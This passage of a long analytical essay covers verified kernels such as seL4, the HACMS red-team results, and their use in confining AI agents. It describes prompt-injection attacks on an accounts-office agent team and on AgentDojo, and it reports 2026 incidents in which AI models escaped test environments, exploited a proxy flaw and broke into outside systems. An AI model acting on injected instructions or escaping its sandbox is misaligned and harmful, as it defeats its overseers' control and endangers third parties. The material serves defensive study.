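Isolation alone could not have stopped the camera attack, because the camera has a legitimate role in steering the helicopter. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the camera can lock onto a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that spot. The mission software therefore has to accept data from the camera and check it. The builders also added a geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take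 the aircraft out of its area.

### What the test could not show

Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's closing verdict on the verified components, in which "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises were identified". Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the organisation that led the Red Team, credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack. It also lists what was still wrong:

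- One of the aircraft could leave its geofenced area, and the attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor. Both were errors in specifications.
- The radio links had vulnerabilities. DARPA had ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope early on.
- Engineers who were not experts in the verification tools sometimes believed they had guarantees that the tools did not give.

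In its own case study, *HACMS*, DARPA makes the stronger claim that the helicopter has "yet to be successfully hacked". The claim describes the isolation results more accurately than the vehicles as a whole.

The rules also excluded jamming, stolen operator credentials and hardware faults. The Red Team's goal was to disrupt the vehicles or break out of a partition, so a timing attack that only read a key would not have met it.

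Besides putting a proved kernel underneath, the builders added authentication, rewrote code in a safer language and split the software into components. No comparison vehicle had the same components on a small kernel without proofs, so the test also cannot show how much the proofs contributed.

A later demonstration for DEF CON, a hackers' conference, has the same limitation, because the two quadcopters it compared differed in their whole architecture, not just in their kernels. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that attackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it away, while the HACMS version withstood attack. Heiser adds that nobody won DARPA's "steal this drone" challenge at the 2021 conference.

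### 115 critical flaws in Linux

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) tried to separate the effect of a small kernel from that of a proof. They examined all 115 Linux flaws listed as critical (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10) in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities in late 2017.

For each flaw, they considered what the same mistake would have done in an imaginary operating system with all of Linux's functions, built as separate programs on seL4. The potential victim was an imaginary application with no bugs of its own, which needed the network, stored files and the display. Two of the authors judged every flaw independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. Three flaws had too little documentation to judge. The other 112 came out as follows:

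| Effect on the application in the imaginary system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, even if the kernel has no proof | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter data through a service | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A malicious packet could overwrite kernel memory on Linux, but in the imaginary system it could take over only the driver, which the application doesn't use. One of the 12 let a program on some Nexus phones gain kernel privileges through an error in memory permissions. A kernel has to manage those permissions itself, so splitting up the system would not have helped. One of the five was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed a connection that also let it replace the phone's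 firmware, and an attacker who did that would control the phone before any kernel started.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 percent of the 112 flaws would no longer be critical. Most of that improvement comes from splitting up the system, since by their figures a microkernel without any proof would bring 95 of the flaws, or 85 percent, below critical. The 12 that need a proof matter more than their number suggests, because each is a flaw in the kernel itself and would give an attacker control of the whole machine.

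The 96 percent also includes the 43 flaws that still let an attacker read or alter data. They no longer count as critical because the damage doesn't spread to the rest of the machine, but it may still be serious for someone who loses their files. The figure also depends on applications protecting themselves against the services they use, for example by encrypting files before storing them. Biggs and colleagues admit that this is a best case and that most existing programs do not work this way.

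The judgements are counterfactual, since the system was imaginary. Biggs and colleagues subtracted Linux's flaws without adding any that the new system would have had. They assumed, for instance, that a verified kernel could not mishandle memory permissions, but seL4's crash on 32-bit Arm processors came from a missing check on a page of memory. Some verdicts were also hard to reach. In the paper's text, one file-system flaw threatens only availability, but the table also lists confidentiality and integrity.

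Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and his co-authors worked at the same institutions. He called the design of Linux, Windows and macOS "fundamentally and irreparably broken" for security in his blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018). The study is good evidence that this design makes flaws much more damaging. It is weaker evidence for the exact percentages and provides little evidence of how much a proof adds.

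### Small kernels without a proof

QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx are commercial systems with small kernels, and manufacturers routinely use QNX where failures can kill. Heiser cites critical flaws in all three from the public vulnerability list as evidence that a small kernel reduces the opportunities for attack without removing them. Only a kernel flaw would count against small kernels, and because he names no individual flaw, his citation does not establish whether the flaws were in the kernels or in the software supplied with them. A certificate like the one for INTEGRITY-178B does not prove that the code is correct.

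seL4's own history is better evidence. Specialists designed it to be small, yet its first version had at least 160 defects, and its configurations without proofs had the four critical faults that developers fixed between 2024 and 2026.

### When anyone can search the code

Finding such faults used to take rare skill and a lot of time. In November 2026, Zhang reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used an AI system codenamed MDASH to find them in Linux. The lab sent the Linux developers 59 bug reports, which led to 33 entries in the CVE catalogue and 38 merged fixes. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave a local user root access, which a kernel is supposed to prevent.

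The 2018 study probably includes few flaws of this kind, because the severity score rates network attacks higher than local exploits, which require the attacker to be on the machine already. But local exploits matter wherever one computer runs programs that must be protected from each other.

When bugs become easier to find, both attackers and defenders benefit, but how much each gains depends on the size of the code. Linux probably contains tens of thousands of bugs, so fixing a few dozen hardly changes an attacker's chances of finding another, and developers keep adding new code. Defenders also have to fix bugs as fast as they are reported, and Microsoft's 59 reports had led to 38 merged fixes by publication.

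In a kernel of 10,000 lines, defenders have a realistic chance of finding nearly every vulnerability before attackers do. AI searches could therefore make small kernels without proofs considerably safer. They are no substitute for a proof, but AI has also made proofs easier to produce.

Attackers of a verified kernel will have more success searching the assembly code, the hardware, the permissions and the specification than the proved code. The 2026 audit of seL4 concentrated on the unproved parts for the same reason.

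According to DARPA, embedded systems (computers built into other machines) traditionally relied on obscurity and on having no network connection. Obscurity can protect software regardless of its quality, but it offers little protection if an AI system can study an unfamiliar program with little effort.

### Where verified kernels run

seL4 is in cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. Heiser also lists SureVoice, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and national security systems that he does not name. UNSW's *trustworthy systems*, a page from the university where Heiser works, adds AltaCrypt, a secure communication device that several defence forces use. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Nearly all of these are embedded systems with a fixed set of programs.

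seL4 is not more common partly because it comes with so little software that Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". A company can run Linux in a virtual machine to get drivers and other missing parts, as Boeing did for the camera, but that Linux is as easy to break into as before.

Another reason is a shortage of skills. According to Heiser, it takes a long time to learn to design a good system on seL4. Most of the successful products came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. The helicopter is a partial counterexample, since Boeing's own engineers did most of the work, with help from the researchers. Ready-made systems such as LionsOS and the commercial Kry10 OS should make designing such systems easier. For example, a second-year student wrote one of LionsOS's network drivers.

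Microkernels have also had a reputation for being slow since the 1980s. IBM lost about $2 billion on one microkernel system, Workplace OS. The basic overhead is real, because a request to a separate program requires four switches between user and kernel mode instead of two, and the processor must also change page tables twice.

Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates the cost for a busy system that makes 61,000 system calls per second. He assumes that each call needs two round trips between programs, at 1,000 processor cycles per trip:

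2 × 61,000 × 1,000 = 122 million cycles per second.

A processor running at 3 billion cycles per second would spend about 4 percent of its time on this. Heiser considers the estimate conservative, but it comes from the kernel's designer and is not a measurement of a complete replacement for Linux. Verification seems to slow the kernel only slightly. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 sends a message in 227 cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified microkernel.

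Companies have little commercial reason to overcome these obstacles. Fisher and colleagues point out that verification delays a product, while the law has traditionally not held software makers responsible for flaws in their code. A company therefore loses sales if it releases a product late, while its customers bear most of the cost if the product is insecure.

### A clean record and few attackers

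In the published tests, nobody broke out of a partition that seL4 enforced. This may be because few people have tried. Criminals can make more money from a flaw in Linux or Windows, which run on far more machines. The lack of reported breaches from military users is weak evidence of security, as it was for the security kernels of the 1980s.

The crash on 32-bit Arm processors shows how long a serious fault can survive under these conditions. The fault was present throughout HACMS and the DEF CON challenge, and nobody fixed it until July 2026. The HACMS quadcopter probably escaped it only because it used seL4 as a hypervisor, a configuration the fault did not affect. If seL4 had as many attackers as Linux, someone would probably have found the fault earlier.

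A lack of attackers cannot fully explain this record. The Red Team had the source code, six weeks and root access next to the flight-critical software, and still could not break out. Developers have also repeatedly found serious faults in the unproved parts of seL4 but, according to the seL4 Foundation, no functional correctness defect in the proved code. That difference is hard to explain by a lack of attention, which should have hidden defects in both. The comparison is imperfect because people who know about the proofs tend to look for faults elsewhere. A search like Microsoft's, aimed at the proved code, would be a better test.

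## Can a verified kernel hold AI agents to their permissions?

In the HACMS test, attackers began with full control of a virtual machine on seL4 and could not get out of it. Companies now accept a similar risk on purpose when they let AI agents handle their email, code and payments. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model for the next action and carries it out. The model's output may be wrong or controlled by an attacker, so the agent needs limits that hold whatever the output is. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built and tested a system in which seL4 enforces those limits.

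### Orders hidden in an email

In each round, the agent sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as one for reading email. The model chooses a tool, and the agent runs it and adds the result to the conversation. A stranger's email therefore reaches the model as text alongside the user's request. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or another document, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them.

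Alhindi mentions an attack of this kind on GitHub, a website where programmers keep their code. An agent reading reports about a public project found one that contained instructions to copy data from private projects into a public place. The agent followed them, and nothing stopped it because its access token covered every project.

Developers can train models to give such text less weight. Injections then work less often, but attackers who adapt still get through. Alhindi therefore treats the model as untrusted, along with all the other code in the agent.

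### Five agents and five tools on one kernel

The main example is the accounts office of a small firm. A coordinator takes requests from the user and hands work to three other agents. The invoice agent gets invoices from an email agent, the only one that can read suppliers' mail, and compares them with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them. The agents' tools are the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger of who did what, and the bank.

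Each agent and each tool is a separate program with its own memory and its own capabilities, which the builder fixes in advance with the Microkit. To use a tool, an agent makes a call on a channel, and the kernel checks that the agent holds the capability for that channel. The email agent can call only the inbox, so it cannot pay anyone even if an email prompts its model to try. The bank's approval and payment functions have separate channels, each available to a different agent, so neither agent can both approve and make a payment.

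The bank also needs to know who approved what. Each capability for a channel carries a number, called a badge, that the caller cannot change. The kernel passes the badge to the tool with every call. If a hijacked agent claims to be the approval agent, the bank still identifies it by its badge.

Agents hand work to each other through pairs of memory regions. One agent can write to the first region and only read the second, and the other agent has the opposite rights. If an agent tries to write anywhere else, it causes a fault, and a supervisor program leaves that agent stopped while the others keep running. Each agent has its own budget of processor time, and tools run on the caller's budget, so an agent that makes too many tool calls uses up only its own time.

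The kernel restricts which functions an agent may call, but it cannot check whether a particular call is sensible, so the approval agent can still approve a false invoice. The kernel also doesn't inspect the content of messages between agents, so a hidden instruction can pass from one to the next along permitted links.

### A rule that each agent keeps and the team breaks

To limit the harm from prompt injection, Meta recommends a guideline called the Rule of Two, under which no single agent combines all three of these properties: it reads untrusted input (U), it can reach private data (P), and it can change something or send something out (C). An attacker who steers an agent with all three can make it leak or misuse private data.

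| Agent | U | P | C | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | | | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | | Records | Ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | | Bank status | List of payees, ledger, stopping agents | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Approval | | Records | Approvals, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Payment | | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |

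Alhindi wrote a program that applies the rule to the whole team before the system starts. It draws an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can write something that y reads, either through a link or through a shared tool such as the ledger. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach by following the arrows, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

some agent in both R(U) and R(P) can call a function labelled C.

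Untrusted text enters through the email agent. It can pass to the invoice agent and from there to the coordinator, and the invoice agent's notes in the ledger carry it to the approval and payment agents. The four agents that receive it from the email agent, directly or indirectly, also have private data and the power to act.

Most companies could not run this check reliably, because their agents' permissions are scattered across tokens, files, network rules and program code. Here the graph's arrows come from the Microkit's description of the system and the list of capabilities built from it, and the kernel enforces exactly those capabilities. The graph therefore contains every declared path, but it omits timing channels, as seL4's proofs do.

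To test whether the danger was real, Alhindi wrote an email with a genuine invoice that matched an order in the firm's records. The email said that the supplier had changed banks and included a note asking "any AI assistant" to update the account before approval. Alhindi ran the team 40 times on a mailbox with this email and two honest invoices. The note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in seven of them the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. No money went to the attacker, because the invoices had already been approved with the old account details, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

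The team needed only a few facts from each email, such as the invoice number and the total. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program that extracts those fields without using a model and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

The parser does the same job as the censor in Rushby's encryption device, and both belong to the trusted base. The whole-team check relies on the parser to pass on only checked fields. If a sender could put a sentence into the field for the supplier's name, the team would still pass the check. A parser also doesn't help when an agent has to read the untrusted text itself, for example to summarise a customer's complaint. The builder then has to remove that agent's private data or its power to act, or cut its links to agents that have both.

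### How many attacks the kernel stopped

Alhindi ran a broader test with AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent a task in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent's tools return. The test covered the benchmark's banking and office-chat parts, with 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack, each run three times. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model.

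Moving the agent onto seL4 made little difference by itself. Attacks succeeded in 52 percent of runs with the ordinary benchmark, and in 48 percent when the agent ran on seL4 with access to every function. When the agent held capabilities only for the functions its task needed, the figure fell to 7 percent. The model still received the full list of functions, but the kernel refused all 2,095 attempted calls that the agent had no capability for.

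The 48 percent corresponds to 358 successful attacks. With the shorter list of permissions, the kernel stopped 233 of these by refusing a call that the attack needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the instruction that time, and 35 succeeded again. Another 17 attacks that had failed before now succeeded, for a total of 52. All 52 used only functions that the user's task required. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient.

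A fooled model often fails to carry out the attack, so Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required. With access to every function, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With the shorter list, the kernel stopped it in 181 of those 248, or 73 percent. The 27 percent that still succeeded is probably a better guide than the 7 percent to what a competent attacker could achieve.

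The limits may have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, it completed 58 percent of its tasks with the limits, compared with 68 percent when it had every function. Alhindi reports that the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The permissions were also ideal, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own model solutions. In practice, someone has to grant permissions before knowing exactly what the user will ask, and will probably grant more than the task needs. *Sapien* (2026), another system for controlling agents, generates a policy from the user's request and checks each call against the policy and the previous calls. This saves people from writing a list of permissions for every task, but a generated policy can be wrong too, and may block a legitimate way of doing the work.

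### What seL4 added to the result

Alhindi did not test the same list of permissions on an ordinary operating system. A simple Linux filter that rejected every function outside the list would probably have stopped the fooled model just as often, because the model only requested forbidden functions and, like the script, never attacked the mechanism that blocked them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for short permission lists but provides little evidence about the value of a verified kernel.

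The choice of kernel should matter when an attacker who controls the agent's code attacks the mechanism that enforces the agent's permissions. On Linux, the attacker could look for a kernel flaw like those that Microsoft's researchers exploited. seL4 is a far smaller kernel, and some of its configurations have a proof of integrity.

seL4's proofs do not cover any part of the configuration that Alhindi's prototype used. The prototype ran a debugging build of seL4's mixed-criticality version, which it needed for the time budgets, on a 64-bit Arm board emulated in software by QEMU. Alhindi did not measure the system's speed because timings under QEMU would not reflect real hardware.

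The trusted base also contains much more than the kernel. Alhindi lists the tools, the device drivers, the supervisor and the program that turns a short policy file into the full description of the system. The policy file must also correctly express its writer's intent. A relay on the host computer, outside seL4, passes messages between the agents and the model, and holds the access key and every conversation.

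The relay cannot call a tool, but it supplies the replies that all five agents act on. An attacker who took it over could tell the approval agent to approve a payment and the payment agent to make it. A model that cheated could do the same, since all the agents use the same one. Splitting a sensitive power between two agents protects against an attacker who has hijacked one of them, but not against one who controls the replies to both.

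The design suits teams with a fixed job. If agents could create new agents while running, nobody could read the whole system's permissions in advance. Existing agent software also does not run directly on seL4, so Alhindi wrote the agents in a reduced version of Python and the tools in C.

### Tracking where the data has been

A capability for sending money does not specify who may receive it. Some component has to check the details of a call and where they came from to stop the attacks that got through. CaMeL, for example, can refuse a payment if the recipient's name came from an email. Alhindi suggests putting such checks in a separate trusted program that no agent can bypass.

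Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built such a checker for agents that type commands into a Linux computer. Suppose an agent may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload a harmless status report, but must not send the inventory out. It gives three commands:

1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands are identical, so a fixed list of permitted commands must either allow both or forbid both. Tether gives every file a label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in order of strictness. After a copy, the new file's label is

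label(copy) = the stricter of label(original) and label(folder).

The second command therefore changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive, and Tether rejects the third. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files. Tether also keeps a label for the agent. Once the agent has read a Sensitive file, anything it writes may contain what it read, so Tether treats its later output as Sensitive too.

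Tether checks what a command does when run, rather than predicting it from the text, because a command may start a script that does almost anything. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, records the system calls and holds back any network request. It works out a series of simple actions from these records, such as "copy" or "upload", and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both the changes and the requests.

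The policy is a program in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven properties of their 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. Another is that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading untrusted or sensitive data.

These proofs cover the simple actions but not the program that derives them from system calls. If that program misses an action, the policy is not applied to it. Sistla and colleagues tested the program with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get around it. At first the agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, partly because Tether did not track files with more than one name. After two rounds of repairs, the agent no longer succeeded. Fonseca and colleagues had found most of their bugs at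 the same kind of boundary between verified and unverified code.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly interfered with 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues compared it with the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a language model reviews each command. This mode blocked 91.6 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7 percent of harmless runs. When the researchers gave the model Tether's policy, false alarms fell to 3.5 percent, but it blocked only 89.2 percent of the attacks.

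The perfect score may overstate how well Tether would handle unfamiliar attacks, because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by trying it on benchmark runs. The score also leaves out attacks that Tether cannot follow. By the researchers' count, 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require someone to judge content, as when an agent puts harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. Many of the other excluded attacks involve databases or background processes, which Tether can only forbid altogether.

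Even within its scope, Tether cannot guarantee noninterference, because checking it requires comparing two executions, and a monitor observes only the one that happens.

| | Alhindi's system | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | May this agent call this function? | May this action follow what the agent has already done? |
| Subject of the proofs | The kernel, in other configurations | The policy |
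| Trusted without a full proof | Tools, drivers, supervisor, set-up programs, relay, QEMU | Linux kernel, recording of system calls, temporary file layer, network proxy, derivation of actions |
| Attacks it lets through | Misuse of functions the task needs | Harmful content in permitted files |

Each system has proofs where the other has unverified code. Tether's base includes the whole Linux kernel, and Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on that kernel from their claims. An obvious way to combine the two systems would be to run Tether's network proxy and policy on a verified kernel, outside a Linux virtual machine. An attacker who took over the Linux guest could still falsify the record of system calls, but could reach the network only through the proxy.

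### Test environments that failed in 2026

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of these cases happened while the companies were testing how well the models could attack computers, so the models had the skill and a reason to look for a way out.

In July, OpenAI was running such a test in an environment whose only permitted connection was to a proxy that fetched software packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through the company's research systems to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Alhindi says "what failed was the limit" and cites the case as a reason to build on seL4.

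A verified kernel would not have fixed the proxy. The models had permission to send it requests, and the kernel would have delivered them. Isolation might have made the next steps harder, but the models also moved between machines, and a kernel controls only the programs on its own machine. OpenAI later addressed this more directly. According to SecurityWeek, it required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and rearranged its network so that one compromised program could not open a path to the internet by itself.

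On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot from an environment without internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent sent its queries through a basic network service that the environment still offered. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions and paused training again. seL4 would also have allowed this traffic, because the environment's configuration allowed it. A complete list of channels, like the one Alhindi's check uses, would have shown the service, but someone would still have had to realise that it could carry messages out.

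EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* concludes from the July incident that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. That goes a little further than the evidence, since that environment was not fully isolated. But a model that does useful work usually needs some connection to the outside, and whatever handles that connection becomes part of the trusted base.

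Anthropic's cases were simpler. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner, and Anthropic later found a fourth. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything" and that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

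Even a flawless kernel would have enforced that configuration as written. Checking the connection before each test would have helped, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do so. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Alhindi's prototype could have had the same problem, because QEMU's settings control what its agents can reach on the network, and the description used for the whole-team check doesn't include those settings.

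A finding from October 2026 fits the case for a verified kernel much better. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new containment, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the results. A verified hypervisor is designed to keep virtual machines isolated.

seL4 could not simply have taken over that job, because the proofs do not yet extend to its hypervisor for 64-bit Intel-type machines or to the many processor cores of a server that trains AI models. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is probably closer to what such a company could use.

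## Does the case carry over when the trusted layer is itself an AI model?

seL4 can stop an agent from calling the bank, but as Alhindi concedes, it cannot tell whether a payment the agent may make is the right one. Another component has to judge that, and for open-ended work it probably has to understand what the agent is doing. Several groups have therefore proposed a trusted AI layer, a single component that every consequential action of other AI systems must pass through. It is either an AI model itself or a program built around one. If it wrongly approves an action, there may be nothing behind it to prevent the harm, so it belongs to the trusted base just as a kernel does.

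### Trusting a proof instead of the AI that found it

Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can take enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for the proof language Metamath written in only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proofs, just as untrusted search tools do for seL4.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea to an AI's effects on the outside world. Their design has three components:

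- The world model describes mathematically what will happen if the AI takes a given action.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the AI or its output meets the specification.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates DNA sequences to the diseases and poisons they could produce, and the specification sets the maximum acceptable risk. An AI submits a sequence with a proof that the risk is below that maximum, and the machine makes the DNA only if the verifier accepts the proof. People don't have to know how the AI found the sequence or what its aims are, but they do have to trust the verifier, the world model, the specification and the controls that stop the machine from working without approval.

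Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests are at levels 1 and 2. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks world models. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. seL4's integrity theorem comes fairly close to this, because it holds for anything user programs do within their capabilities, so it doesn't require predicting their behavior. A specification about harmful DNA does need a world model, because the harm depends on facts about human bodies.

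Tegmark and Omohundro would apply proofs to nearly all important machines. Programs would be proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. Chips, drones and laboratory equipment would run nothing else, and would erase their cryptographic keys if their sensors detected tampering. AI could write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker. They cite seL4 as a system verified by people "with gargantuan effort". They expected AI to make such work fast and cheap, and the xv6 project suggests that they were right.

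The programs in this plan would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote the network's method in Python. The researchers then proved in Dafny that this method adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and a language model has learned a great deal that is much harder to write down than addition.

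Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property can't be proved, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is correct for the machine the proof describes. But Meltdown exploited processor behaviour that seL4's model left out, so a proof does not rule out every attack on the real machine.

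### How Britain's gatekeeper became a toolkit

The largest public attempt to build a trusted layer of this kind has changed its aims. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally wanted its Safeguarded AI programme to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple directed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and has a budget of £59 million.

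The programme cancelled its machine-learning work in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have rejected every team that applied, because he expected ordinary AI models to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports that the £18 million for this work went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

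The programme also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, it invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack such components. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. This is much closer to HACMS, which Ammann cites as a precedent, than to a gatekeeper for AI agents.

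None of these reasons implies that a gatekeeper is impossible, but the programme is due to end in late 2027 and no longer plans to demonstrate one. Building a world model also takes a lot of work, even for a single industry. In one of the programme's early projects, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing which problems to address, and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved.

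Ammann expects that as proofs take less effort to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully, as they did in the xv6 project.

### Letting a model judge the danger

In another proposal, a model itself decides which actions are safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. As a guardrail for another AI, it would work in three steps:

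1. It lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, it rejects the action.

Suppose the rule forbids harming patients, and a hospital's AI proposes a treatment with unpleasant but temporary side effects. "Harm" could mean only lasting injury, or it could include any suffering. The guardrail would probably reject the treatment because one plausible interpretation forbids it. The guardrail can therefore work with a vague rule, but it may block many useful actions.

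Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to trust such a model. It would keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan over time. Its users could ask what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which would remove the incentive to influence events through its predictions. It would also give simpler theories a higher initial probability. Each extra bit of description would halve that probability, so adding a hidden goal that took 10 bits to describe would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely at the outset.

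Bengio and colleagues also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, which the model should approach as it gets more computing power. But this describes the long-run result of training and does not limit the errors of any particular model. A neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and they expect many of its quick answers to remain hard to interpret. They also write that more research is needed on whether the guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an AI that hides its goals.

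In the short term, they would adapt existing language models as guardrails, which they admit are "not perfectly reliable". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-wrote, rates a written rule that a black-box AI interprets as only a level 2 specification out of 7. With either version, users have to trust the whole model, its training and the choice of threshold. A second copy could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes.

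### Keeping the model behind an ordinary program

CaMeL limits what a model can do. A planner model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper, describes the model as a black box because the checks do not depend on how it works.

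Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The planner writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and submits the payment to the bank. Text in the email cannot add a step to this program. The interpreter labels the account number as coming from an email, and the policy can require the user's confirmation before any payment to such an account.

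Users still have to trust the planner to understand the request. If it writes a program that pays the wrong bill, the interpreter will run it as long as the policy allows each call. Users also have to trust the interpreter and the policy. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, strong guarantees about information flow are impossible because the interpreter inherits Python features such as reflection, which lets a program inspect itself as it runs. The paper recommends a simpler language in which every loop has a limit. Hyperkernel's designers similarly restricted system calls to a bounded number of steps.

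*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a formally verified boundary around an AI. The proof holds for any action the AI chooses that the interface can express, regardless of the AI's intelligence or intentions. seL4's proofs treat user programs in the same way. The method is also similar, with a forward simulation connecting an abstract specification of the boundary to a more detailed state machine, which a Dafny program refines.

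The Dafny compiler translates the program into Python, so users have to trust the compiler and the software that runs Python. The theorem also assumes that events in the formal model match what happens outside it. The theorem can establish that an AI never sends a forbidden kind of request, but not that an allowed request is wise.

### Testing each component like a kernel

The table shows how well the parts of each proposal that users would have to trust meet five demands. Three come from the 1972 panel, and the builders of verified kernels added the other two, a precise specification and a proof.

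| Component | Always invoked? | Resists tampering? | Small? | Precisely specified? | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, for comparison | Yes | Yes, if the hardware is correct | About 10,000 lines | Yes | In verified configurations |
| Proof checker | If machines refuse unapproved actions | Depends on the computer it runs on | A few hundred lines | Yes | Feasible |
| World model and safety specification | If the verifier always uses them | Depends on who can change them | For narrow tasks | For narrow tasks | Not that they match the world |
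| Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware | By design | Planned sensors and key erasure | Depends on the device | For narrow tasks | Not yet |
| Scientist AI as guardrail | If every action goes through it | Attackers can write part of its input | No | No | No |
| CaMeL's planner | Yes, for plans | Instructions in emails do not reach it | No | No | No |
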